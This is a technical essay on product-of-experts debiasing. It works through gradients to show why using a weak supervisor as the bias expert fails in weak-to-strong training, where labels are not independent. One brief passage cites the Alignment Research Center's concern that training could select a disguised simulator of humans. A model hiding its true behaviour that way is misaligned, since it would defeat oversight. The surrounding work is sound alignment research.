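# Using the weak supervisor as the bias expert in product-of-experts training

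## Product-of-experts training and the proposal to use the supervisor

Product-of-experts training is a way to keep a machine-learning model from relying on a known shortcut in its training data. During training, the model's predictions are multiplied by those of a second, frozen model, the bias expert, which has learned only the shortcut. The expert already predicts the examples that the shortcut solves, so the main model gains little from learning it too and has to learn other patterns. Researchers developed the method around 2019 for language tasks with human-supplied labels. Its effect is less clear when a weaker model supplies the labels.

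*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, trains two language models to pick the better of two chatbot answers to the same question. The models are Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. The small model learns the task from one part of a dataset and labels another part, and the large model trains on those labels. Some of the labels are wrong, perhaps because the small model tends to pick the longer answer. Someone might propose to factor out these errors by making the small model the bias expert. Training would then treat the small model's prediction patterns as the shortcut and push the large model towards something else. But the small model wrote the labels, so it predicts the correct ones as readily as the wrong ones, and the method would reduce the influence of both.

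In this arrangement, the small model is the supervisor, its judgments are weak labels, and the large model is the student. A gold label is one that researchers obtained independently of both the supervisor and the bias expert and take as correct.

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

Much of the early work on the method concerns natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the two standard English datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men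 on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that there are at least three people on the dock, the neutral one is that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

Workers who write thousands of hypotheses fall into habits. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Added purposes and causes became signs of a neutral pair. To test how well such clues predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

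Word overlap is another shortcut. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. A model that relies on this pattern will decide that "The man hit a dog" entails "The dog hit a man", an example from *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019). *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to measure the problem. Every word of each hypothesis also appears in its premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. Models with ordinary training tend to label nearly all the pairs as entailments.

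### The two-stage recipe

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) proposed a two-stage remedy, which He and colleagues also published at about the same time. The first stage trains a deliberately limited model, called the bias expert, on the task. To capture the negation shortcut, the bias expert might receive only the hypothesis. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier on a handful of features, such as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The bias expert's weights are then frozen. The second stage trains the main model on the full input, but computes the loss on the product of the two models' predictions. At test time the main model is used alone.

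Write s_k for the probability that the expert gives to class k and p_k for the probability that the main model gives to it. The product of experts, an idea that goes back to Geoffrey Hinton, is

q_k = s_k p_k / Σ_j s_j p_j

where the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy with q in place of p:

L = −Σ_k t_k log q_k

Here t is the target, which for a single-class label is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Let z_k be the main model's logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into p. Then q is the softmax of z_k + log s_k, which means that the expert acts as a fixed offset on each score. Differentiating the loss gives

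∂L/∂z_k = q_k − t_k

In ordinary training the corresponding term is p_k − t_k, so the method's only effect on a single example is to replace p with q in the gradient.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train the two models together instead of in stages, but their gradient for the main model has the same form, and they work out two limits. An expert that spreads its probability evenly over the classes leaves q equal to p, so training proceeds as usual. An expert that is certain of the labelled class makes q equal to t, so the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from the example. Most examples fall between these limits, and the discount is the reduction in their gradient that occurs because the expert already predicts the label.

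An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Two sentence pairs both have hypotheses containing "not". The first pair is a contradiction, and the second is neutral, like "I love dogs" followed by "I don't love cats". The expert, which receives only the hypotheses, gives contradiction a probability of 0.80 for both pairs. The main model does not yet favor any label.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
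|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, s | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Main model, p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product, q | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Label is contradiction: ordinary gradient, p − t | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| Label is contradiction: gradient with expert, q − t | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Label is neutral: ordinary gradient, p − t | 0.30 | −0.70 | 0.40 |
| Label is neutral: gradient with expert, q − t | 0.04 | −0.88 | 0.84 |

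Training moves each score against its gradient, so a negative entry raises the score. On the first pair, the upward push on contradiction shrinks from 0.60 to 0.16, about a quarter of its usual size. On the second pair, the expert is wrong, and the push away from contradiction more than doubles, from 0.40 to 0.84. Over a whole dataset, negated hypotheses that fit the pattern count for less and the exceptions count for more. The main model has to use the premise to get the exceptions right.

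Clark and colleagues also give a probabilistic argument for multiplying. Split an input x into its biased features b and everything else, r, and assume that b and r are independent once the label y is known. Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | r) · P(y | b) / P(y)

If the expert supplies P(y | b) and the product fits P(y | x), the main model is left to learn P(y | r), the prediction from everything except the bias. In practice they drop P(y), which for MultiNLI is because the three classes are equally common. They concede that the independence assumption is often too strong. In one synthetic dataset, they added a marker that revealed when the biased feature was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the expert in those cases, giving the class that the feature indicated an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it a third.

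On real data the gains are moderate, and ordinary accuracy falls somewhat. Clark and colleagues found that with BERT, a standard pretrained language model of the time, the recipe raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 67.9% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 84.2% to 83.0%. They point out that the main model has less need to solve examples the expert already handles, which "effectively reduces the amount of training data." This does little harm when the expert is a crude word-overlap classifier, but it could do much more when the expert is good at the task.

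### Training a student on weak labels

The other half of the proposal comes from work on supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. People may eventually have to oversee models whose work they cannot reliably check. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) study this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, with a small model standing in for the human. They first train the small model, the supervisor, on gold labels and have it label a separate set of examples. They then train a larger pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels. They also train another copy of the large model on gold labels and use its accuracy as the ceiling.

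Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student reaches 70%, then the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% on reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, as in the opening example.

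One likely reason for the shortfall is that the student copies the supervisor's errors, since plain training rewards it for matching the weak labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits these labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero. In their experiments, students consistently agreed with their supervisors, often at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they had learned some of the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels often rose and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires gold labels.

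Statistical theory supports the same conclusion. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, models the problem as regression and finds that training on weak labels does not give a consistent estimator, one that approaches the true function as data accumulate. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove that, for kernel methods, a student trained to match a teacher's outputs can be left with a constant error however many examples it receives. They propose using the teacher to estimate the errors in the student's predictions, which differs from using the teacher as an expert in a product.

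Students do not always copy the supervisor's errors, though. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with those errors less than smaller ones did. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offer the explanation that a student improves on its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. A student is therefore likely to pick up a consistent preference for long answers, which is easy to fit, unlike scattered mistakes.

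A systematic error of that kind closely resembles a dataset shortcut, and Burns and colleagues make the same connection. They attribute the bias in weak labels to the weak model's lack of capability and call their setting "a particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown."

### The case for using the supervisor as the expert

The usual method requires a known bias, because someone has to decide what the bias expert should capture. For natural language inference, identifying the biases took several years of published research. For judging chatbot answers, the list of candidates is long and still growing. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a separate measure for each bias it handles: answer length in characters, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution*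 (2026) collects evidence of others, including a preference for answers that agree with the user and sensitivity to the order of the answers. It argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization pressure. It also cites a case in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

Using the supervisor as the expert would remove the need to list errors in advance. Every wrong weak label is by definition a supervisor error, so this expert would cover all the errors that need removing, including those nobody has noticed. A hand-built expert covers only the ones its designers thought of. The supervisor also already has to run on every training example to produce the labels, and the same computation gives the probabilities the product needs. The student would train on q instead of p, and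 the rest of the pipeline would stay the same.

The proposal is best understood as a natural transfer of the method to this setting, since several lines of existing work come close to it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses proposals similar in spirit, which use the task of predicting humans to steer a model away from merely simulating them. The centre objects that training could select a disguised simulator that does badly on the prediction task but still simulates the human.

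The closest precedent is *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020). Its bias expert is TinyBERT, a small general-purpose language model with 4 million parameters, compared with the main model's 110 million. Sanh and colleagues trained TinyBERT on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, without specifying any biases, and then examined 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% of them it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap, so it had learned both of the known shortcuts. With TinyBERT as the expert, the main model's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS rose from 27% to 56%, while its MultiNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. A weak model can therefore serve as a bias expert without a list of biases, at least when its errors come from shortcuts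 like these.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the method to pairs of chatbot answers. Their main model has 7 billion parameters and their expert has 560 million. They add noise to the expert's input so that the expert picks up length more than meaning, and they discard the expert before using the main model as a judge. The model sizes and the task are close to those in the opening example.

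However, both experiments, like the original recipe, used labels that the bias expert had not written. Sanh and colleagues relied on gold labels to identify the small model's errors, and Shen and colleagues trained on human preferences. Under the proposal, the expert's own labels would be the only ones available to correct it.

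## Where the comparison with natural language inference fails

Product-of-experts training works in natural language inference partly because four conditions hold. People wrote the labels without seeing the expert's predictions, the shortcut is roughly separate from the other evidence in the input, the shortcut stops working on the test set, and the expert is too limited to do the task properly. When the weak supervisor serves as the expert, none of these conditions fully holds, and the lack of independent labels is the most serious problem.

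### Labels that can disagree with the expert

Sanh and colleagues work out what the product does to a single example when there are two classes. Let w be the expert's logit for the labelled class, meaning the logarithm of the odds it gives that class, and let m be the main model's. The loss is

L = −m − w + log(1 + exp(m + w))

The gradient pushes m upward with a strength of 1 − σ(m + w), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a logit into a probability. The size of the push depends on how confident the expert is and whether its prediction matches the label. The table shows the size of the push for invented probabilities.

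| Expert's probability for the label | Push if the main model gives the label 0.50 | Push if the main model gives the label 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (certain and correct) | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 (uncertain) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 (certain and incorrect) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

When the expert is confidently wrong, the gradient on the main model stays large even after that model predicts the right answer, because its output has to outweigh the expert's mistake.

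The main model learns to do without the shortcut from examples that the expert gets wrong with high confidence, so Sanh and colleagues checked whether MultiNLI contains such examples for TinyBERT, their small expert, and found that it does. TinyBERT is right on only 67% of the development set, so it mislabels about a third of the examples there.

"Correct" in this analysis means that the expert agrees with the label in the dataset. People supplied the labels in MultiNLI, so agreeing with them is close to being right. If the supervisor is the expert and the labels are its own hard labels, meaning its top class on each example, the expert always agrees with the label. Its probability for the label is then its confidence, c, which is never below 0.5 with two classes, so the bottom row of the table cannot occur.

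The supervisor still makes confident mistakes, but they are now in the top row. If it wrongly prefers the longer of two chatbot answers with 95% confidence, an undecided student gets a push of 0.05 towards the longer answer. The student gets the same push from a pair on which the supervisor is equally confident and right. The discount weakens the push from the error, but no example pushes the student the other way. Labels sampled from the supervisor's distribution would sometimes disagree with its top class, but whether a given draw disagrees doesn't depend on the right answer.

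Sanh and colleagues compare their method with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to mimic a frozen teacher. Their main model is the student and their weak model is the teacher, but the student learns to depart from the teacher where the teacher is wrong. They explain what makes this possible: "To recognize errors from the weak learner, we use the gold labels". Training on weak labels is itself a form of distillation, so using the supervisor as the bias expert trains the student to match the supervisor's answers while discounting those answers because they are the supervisor's.

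Experiments with planted shortcuts show what happens as a bias expert comes closer to predicting every training label. He et al. added a word naming a label to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. The word was correct at a chosen rate in training and random at test time. At a rate of 90%, ordinary training lost about 20% in accuracy, while training with a hypothesis-only expert lost at most about 5%. At 100%, an expert that picks up the added word predicts every training label, so the main model's gradient is zero, and He et al. conclude that more information is needed, such as additional data. Sanh et al. ran a similar test on 20,000 MultiNLI examples. As the rate neared 100%, their main model had very few exceptions left to learn from, and its accuracy fell too. A supervisor that predicts its own hard labels corresponds to a rate of 100%. But its judgments, unlike a random word, are still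 informative at test time, so plain training on them can produce a useful student.

Other debiasing methods depend on outside labels in the same way. *Learning from Failure* (2020) trains a biased model and a debiased model side by side and gives each example the weight

biased model's loss / (biased model's loss + debiased model's loss)

When the debiased model is undecided between two classes, an example gets a weight of 0.81 if the biased model gives its label a probability of 0.05, and a weight of 0.07 if that probability is 0.95. Both losses depend on the label in the dataset, so a wrong label can make an ordinary example look like an exception to the shortcut. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) finds several methods of this type vulnerable to noisy labels. When the biased model wrote the labels, the opposite happens, and its confident mistakes look like easy examples.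 These methods need mostly correct labels from a source other than the biased model.

A better weighting formula would not remove the difficulty, because the weak labels alone do not show where the supervisor is wrong. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write each weak label as the truth plus an error. Adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from the error leaves every weak label unchanged, so the same labels fit a world in which the supervisor is right about something and a world in which it is wrong. In one of their constructions, a student trained on a certain supervisor has a mean squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's if the truth is one function, and 3 lower if the truth is the negative of that function. The unlabelled inputs and weak labels are identical in the two cases, so without gold labels, any rule for deciding whether the student improves on the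 supervisor is wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

Their proofs cover squared loss and students that are linear in the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Burns and colleagues suggest that the supervisor only has to elicit what a pretrained student already knows, rather than teach it the task. That knowledge could help the student resist some errors. But the supervisor's probabilities come from the same model as the labels, so adding them to the loss provides no independent evidence about which labels are wrong.

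### A bias separate from the rest of the evidence

Clark and colleagues derive their product formula in three steps, with b for the biased features, r for the rest of the input and y for the label:

P(y | b, r) ∝ P(y | r) · P(b | y, r)

= P(y | r) · P(b | y)

∝ P(y | r) · P(y | b) / P(y)

The first step applies Bayes' rule with r held fixed. The second uses the independence assumption to drop r from the last factor. The third applies Bayes' rule again to express P(b | y) in terms of P(y | b). The second step is at least plausible for annotation habits. A crowd worker who has to write a contradiction may use "not" whatever the premise is about, so once the label is known, the "not" gives little further information about the premise.

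Now let y be the supervisor's judgment. The natural choice for b is the supervisor's output, its probability for each class, and r is everything else the student can find in the input. The supervisor computes b from the whole input, so b and r remain closely related even when y is known, and the second step fails. An identity that holds without any independence assumption shows what the student would have to contribute:

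P(y | b, r) = P(y | b) · P(r | y, b) / P(r | b)

The expert supplies P(y | b). The remaining ratio measures how much the rest of the input, r, reveals about the label beyond the expert's output. In natural language inference it reveals a great deal, because the premise matters and a hypothesis-only expert doesn't receive it. A weak label, however, depends on the input only through the supervisor's output. Once b is known, r gives no further information about y, so the ratio is 1 for every class and the student's factor has nothing left to explain.

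Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, reach an equivalent result. They show that the main model minimizes the loss when its probabilities are proportional to P(y | x) divided by the expert's probabilities. If the labels follow the supervisor's distribution, P(y | x) equals the expert's probabilities, so the student should give every class the same probability. With hard labels, the student should still slightly favor the supervisor's answer, because the label is certain and the expert gives it only a probability of c.

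The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever the two models share a clue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, point out that an ensemble overuses any information that both its members contain, so training should remove it from one of them. Suppose a clue is right 80% of the time in a task with two equally common classes, and both models give its answer a probability of 0.8. The product of the two models gives that answer a probability of 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, which is too high. The loss falls as the main model's probability moves back towards 0.5, where the product is 0.8 again. Since the expert's weights are frozen, only the main model can stop using the clue.

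Product-of-experts training discourages the student from using the clues that the bias expert uses. In natural language inference, this is the intended result when the clue is a negation word. But a weak supervisor that judges chatbot answers probably uses some poor clues, like length, and some good ones, like whether an answer addresses the question, and the training discourages the student from using either kind.

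### A shortcut that stops working at test time

He and colleagues define dataset bias by what changes between training and test. They split the input into biased features b and a true signal g, and write p for probabilities in the training data and q for those at test time. The definition has three parts:

- p(b) = q(b): the biased features are as common at test time as in training.
- p(g | y) = q(g | y): the signal keeps its relation to the label.
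- p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b): the biased features do not.

A word like "not" is a bias only because crowd workers associated it with contradiction, which other writers may not do. Clark and colleagues (2019) look for an expert that does well in training but is likely to do very badly on the test set. One of their datasets, made of questions about images, is designed so that the most common answers differ between the two sets. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

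TinyBERT also fits the description. On HANS, where every hypothesis reuses the words of its premise, it correctly classifies 99.8% of the entailments and 0.4% of the other pairs. The two groups are equally large, so its overall accuracy is about chance, and a main model can stop relying on word overlap without losing accuracy on HANS.

A supervisor that prefers the better of two answers 75% of the time on the training pairs will do about as well on new pairs of the same kind, so its accuracy does not collapse in this way. Its judgment is still the best single clue to the right answer that the labels contain, and a student that avoids using it loses useful information.

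The supervisor does not fit the definition even if y is the weak label in training and the gold label at test time. The relation between the supervisor's judgment and y then weakens from perfect agreement to 75%, whereas the link between overlap and entailment disappears altogether in HANS. The second part of the definition also fails. The signal does not keep its relation to the label, because it affects a weak label only to the extent that the supervisor notices it. If the supervisor never checks whether an answer is factually correct, the weak labels reflect factual accuracy only where it correlates with something the supervisor does notice. Removing the shortcut in MultiNLI leaves a sound relation between the sentences and the labels, but removing the supervisor's influence from weak labels leaves no such relation.

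In natural language inference, a contradiction with "not" in the hypothesis normally has the right label, but the dataset contains too many pairs like it. The weak supervisor's mistakes are wrong labels on examples that may be perfectly representative. *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* (2019) calls the first problem selection bias, which comes from unrepresentative observations, and the second label bias, which comes from labels whose distribution departs from the ideal. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and some count shortcuts like negation as label bias too. The distinction matters because reweighting examples can correct an unbalanced sample of good labels but cannot turn a wrong label into a right one. Reweighting can reduce the harm from wrong labels only if something indicates which ones are wrong. Burns and colleagues add that the errors in weak labels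 depend on the example, which makes them harder to deal with than uniform label noise.

### An expert that cannot do the task

The early bias experts were limited by design. He et al. give theirs too little input for the task, reasoning that a model that does well without the information it needs is probably exploiting a bias. Nobody can tell whether a premise entails a hypothesis without reading the premise, so nearly everything a hypothesis-only model gets right above chance must come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, and the method can safely discount it.

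The argument weakens as the expert receives more of the input. Another expert used by He and colleagues adds up the word vectors of each sentence, so it receives both sentences without the word order. It scores 81.2% on SNLI, compared with 61.8% for the hypothesis-only expert. They acknowledge that such an expert captures some of the meaning as well as the bias, and the main models lost accuracy as a result. BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 84.7% with the word-vector expert, but only to 89.8% with the hypothesis-only one. For ESIM, an older and less capable model, accuracy was 88.0% without an expert, 62.3% with the word-vector expert and 86.3% with the hypothesis-only one.

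Even a heavily restricted expert discounts some useful examples. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, took examples that both a biased model and an ordinarily trained BERT classified correctly, and removed one word at a time to see which words each model relied on. On MultiNLI, the two models relied on clearly different words in about 32% of these examples, whether the biased model was hypothesis-only or TinyBERT. On a fact-checking dataset, the share was nearly half with TinyBERT. In one MultiNLI contradiction, the biased model relied mostly on "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and "never worked" in the hypothesis. BERT was learning something useful from that example, and discounting it would have reduced that learning. Amirkhani and Pilehvar caution that the words BERT relies on are not always better evidence, since it could be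 using some other shortcut.

Unlike the bias expert in natural language inference, which sees only part of the input, a weak supervisor receives the same question and answers as the student. Its developers train it on gold labels to do the task as well as it can, and many of its correct answers come from valid evidence rather than shortcuts.

The best reply is that small general-purpose models, such as TinyBERT, have worked as bias experts without any restriction on their input. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) use an expert that looks even closer to a supervisor. It is an ordinary BERT model, the same size as the main model, trained on just 2,000 MultiNLI examples. They chose this method after adding an artificial shortcut to part of the dataset and tracking BERT's accuracy during training. Early on, BERT was almost always right when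 the shortcut held and almost always wrong when it did not, so a model that has seen little data relies heavily on simple patterns. When the main model was trained in a product with this expert, its accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 68.5%, about the same as with an expert built specifically for word overlap. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.5% to 80.7%.

These results still depend on independent labels, because all these methods trained the main model on the dataset's own labels. Utama and colleagues identify biased examples by the probability their expert gives to the correct class on training examples it has not seen. A high probability suggests that a simple pattern solves the example, and a probability near zero marks a confident mistake that the main model should learn from. If the expert's own prediction is used as the "correct" class, this probability is always the expert's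 highest, so it can never be near zero.

They also deliberately keep their expert weak. They look for 60–70% accuracy on unseen examples and confidence above 0.9 on more than 90% of predictions. An expert this overconfident makes many confident mistakes, which gold labels turn into strong corrections. Letting the expert get good at the task is risky even with gold labels, as Clark and colleagues found in 2020 when they used more capable, frozen general-purpose models as experts.

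The same overconfidence does harm when the student is trained on the expert's own labels. In a three-class task, an undecided student would normally get a push of 0.67 towards each example's label. If the expert gives that label a probability of more than 0.9, the push is less than 0.1. That would apply to over 90% of the examples, including nearly all of those the expert gets right.

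## What the student learns under hard, soft and sampled labels

Suppose the supervisor gives answer A a probability of 0.80 and answer B a probability of 0.20. Its label can be hard (A), soft (0.80 and 0.20) or sampled (A eight times out of ten). In ordinary training, all three teach the student to prefer A. When the supervisor is also the bias expert, soft and sampled labels teach the student to have no preference, while hard labels still teach it to prefer A, though they push it less strongly. Soft labels are the most relevant case in practice, because Burns and colleagues used them for both their language tasks and reward modelling. They used hard labels only for chess puzzles, where the label was the supervisor's most likely move.

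All three derivations start from the gradient q − t, where q is the product of the supervisor's probabilities s and the student's probabilities p, and differ only in the target t. With two classes, let u = log(c / (1 − c)) be the supervisor's log-odds for its top answer, and let m be the student's log-odds for that answer. The student agrees with the supervisor when m is positive, disagrees when it is negative and is undecided at zero. The product gives the supervisor's answer a probability of σ(m + u).

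### Soft labels

With soft labels, t is s, and the gradient is q − s. It is zero when, for every class k,

s_k p_k / Σ_j s_j p_j = s_k

Dividing both sides by s_k leaves p_k = Σ_j s_j p_j. The right-hand side is the same for every class, so the student's probabilities must all be equal. This is the only minimum as long as the supervisor gives every class some probability. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) splits the cross-entropy into the entropy of the target, which training cannot change, and a divergence that is zero only when the prediction matches the target. In ordinary training, the student has to copy the supervisor to bring the divergence to zero, but in the product the supervisor's probabilities already match the target, so the best student is a uniform one, which leaves them unchanged.

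The uniform student is optimal on every example, regardless of whether the supervisor is confident or correct. Any ordinary classifier can represent it by setting its output-layer weights to zero, so limiting the student's capacity does not rule it out. If a student starts with those weights at zero, its gradient is zero on every example and training never changes it.

Most students start somewhere else. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues built the output layer from the pretrained model's own weights for the tokens "0" and "1", so the student has some preferences before the first update. With two classes, the gradient on m is

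σ(m + u) − σ(u)

which has the same sign as m, so each small step moves m towards zero. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.80, a student that gives the same answer a probability of 0.88 (m = 2) gets a push of 0.17 away from it. A student that gives it only 0.12 (m = −2) gets a push of 0.45 towards it. Both pushes stop at 0.50. Ordinary soft-label training would move both students to 0.80.

If updates on one example didn't affect the others, the margin m would shrink without changing sign, so the student would keep its original answers and accuracy but lose confidence. In a real network the examples share weights, so once the margins are small, updates from other examples can push an answer to either class. A student reduced to guessing scores 50% on a balanced two-class task, which is a PGR of −0.5 if the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%.

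The loss applies only to the training examples. A large network might learn to give uniform predictions on those and keep some of its earlier predictions on unfamiliar inputs, but the latter would come from pretraining.

### Sampled labels and human annotators

A sampled label is a single class drawn from s. Its gradient is q − t, where t is 1 for the drawn class. The average of t over many draws is s, so the expected gradient is again q − s. If the student is undecided and the supervisor's confidence is 0.80, ten typical draws give eight pushes of 0.20 towards the supervisor's answer and two of 0.80 away from it, which cancel.

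Sampling does add noise. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that single labels and their averages have the same expected cross-entropy loss, but that averages vary less. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, gives this difference as one reason soft labels can work better than hard ones. The noise matters more when the average push is zero. If 10,000 examples share a clue and the supervisor's confidence is 0.80 on each, ordinary training on sampled labels gives an undecided student a total push of about 3,000 towards the supervisor's answer, with a standard deviation of 40. In product-of-experts training, the expected total is zero, but the standard deviation is still 40.

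If the student sees the same sampled labels in several passes through the data, it can begin to memorize them. It tends to start with the labels that went against the supervisor's prediction, because these produce the largest gradients. Since these labels were drawn at random, memorizing them does not correct the supervisor's mistakes.

The same calculation applies to human labels. A person cannot supply probabilities for every training example, so someone who wanted to factor out an annotator's errors would train a model to predict the annotator's labels and use it as the bias expert. Human judgments can be inconsistent, so let h_k be the probability that the annotator picks class k. The annotator's labels are draws from h, so the expected gradient is q − h. If the model is accurate, its prediction s equals h, and the student learns a uniform distribution, just as with sampled labels. If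 the annotator is perfectly consistent and the model predicts every answer with near certainty, an undecided student gets almost no gradient.

A less accurate model leaves something to learn. By the result of Xiong and colleagues, the student's best probabilities are then

p_k ∝ h_k / s_k

The student therefore learns the model's errors in predicting the annotator. Suppose the annotator prefers answer A 80% of the time. If the model understates this preference and predicts 70%, the student's best probability for A is 0.63. If the model overstates it and predicts 90%, the student's best probability is 0.31, so the student should prefer B even though the annotator usually picks A and the model predicts that.

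This is useful when the bias expert misses something important by design. Shen and colleagues used a noisy expert that left most of the human judgment, apart from length, for the main model to learn. A better model of the annotators would have left less. Burns and colleagues expect future systems to have salient representations of human behavior, which may make such models easier to build.

### Hard labels

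A hard label sets t to 1 for the supervisor's top answer. With two classes, the loss is the one that Sanh and colleagues analyze, with u as the expert's logit:

L = log(1 + exp(−(m + u)))

The push towards the supervisor's answer is σ(−(m + u)) instead of the ordinary σ(−m).

When the student is undecided, m is zero and the push is 1 − c, compared with 0.5 in ordinary training on hard labels. The table compares the four combinations of label and method.

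| Supervisor's confidence | Soft label, ordinary | Soft label, with expert | Hard label, ordinary | Hard label, with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

In every row, the push from a hard label with the expert equals the ordinary hard-label push minus the ordinary soft-label push. This holds for any number of classes. An undecided student with K classes has p equal to 1/K throughout, which makes q equal to s, and

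(1/K − t) = (1/K − s) + (s − t)

The left-hand side is the ordinary gradient for a hard label, the first term on the right is the ordinary gradient for a soft label, and the last term is the gradient with the expert. The expert removes everything the student would have learned from the supervisor's probabilities, leaving only the effect of rounding them to 0 and 1. This effect is largest where the supervisor is least confident.

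Ordinary soft-label training, by contrast, learns most from the examples on which the supervisor is confident, which can also cause problems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) shrank soft labels towards 0.5 without changing which answer they favored, and found that accuracy fell rapidly under standard cross-entropy as the training signal weakened. They addressed this with a loss function that is less sensitive to the supervisor's confidence. Hard labels also restore the signal on uncertain examples, without a bias expert.

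### A student that already knows the answer

If the student is undecided, a wrong label only deprives it of a chance to learn the right answer. The case for the method is better when the student already has the right answer from pretraining and the supervisor's mistakes could undo it. The table below uses hard labels and a student that assigns a probability of 0.88 to the right answer. The value of m is 2 when the supervisor is right and −2 when it is wrong.

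| Supervisor | u | Pull towards its answer, ordinary | Pull with expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong (c = 0.95) | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Confidently right (c = 0.95) | 3 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Unsure and wrong (c = 0.60) | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Unsure and right (c = 0.60) | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The bias expert reduces a label's influence on the student by about 70% when the supervisor is confident and wrong, and by 94% when it is confident and right. The larger reduction does little harm because the student already gets those examples right. Labels that the supervisor gets wrong with low confidence keep nearly all their influence.

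To see how much time this buys, suppose that m can move freely and that the steps are small. Let t now stand for training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Then m grows at a rate of σ(−(m + u)), and the time it takes to go from m₀ to m₁ is

t = (m₁ − m₀) + e^u (e^{m₁} − e^{m₀})

In ordinary training, where u drops out of the formula, a wrong label takes 2.9 units of time to move the student from −2 to 0, where it no longer prefers the right answer. With the expert, the same move takes 3.3 units if the supervisor is unsure and 19.4 if it is confident. If training stopped after 10 units, the student would therefore still prefer the right answer if the supervisor was confident, but the wrong one if the supervisor was unsure.

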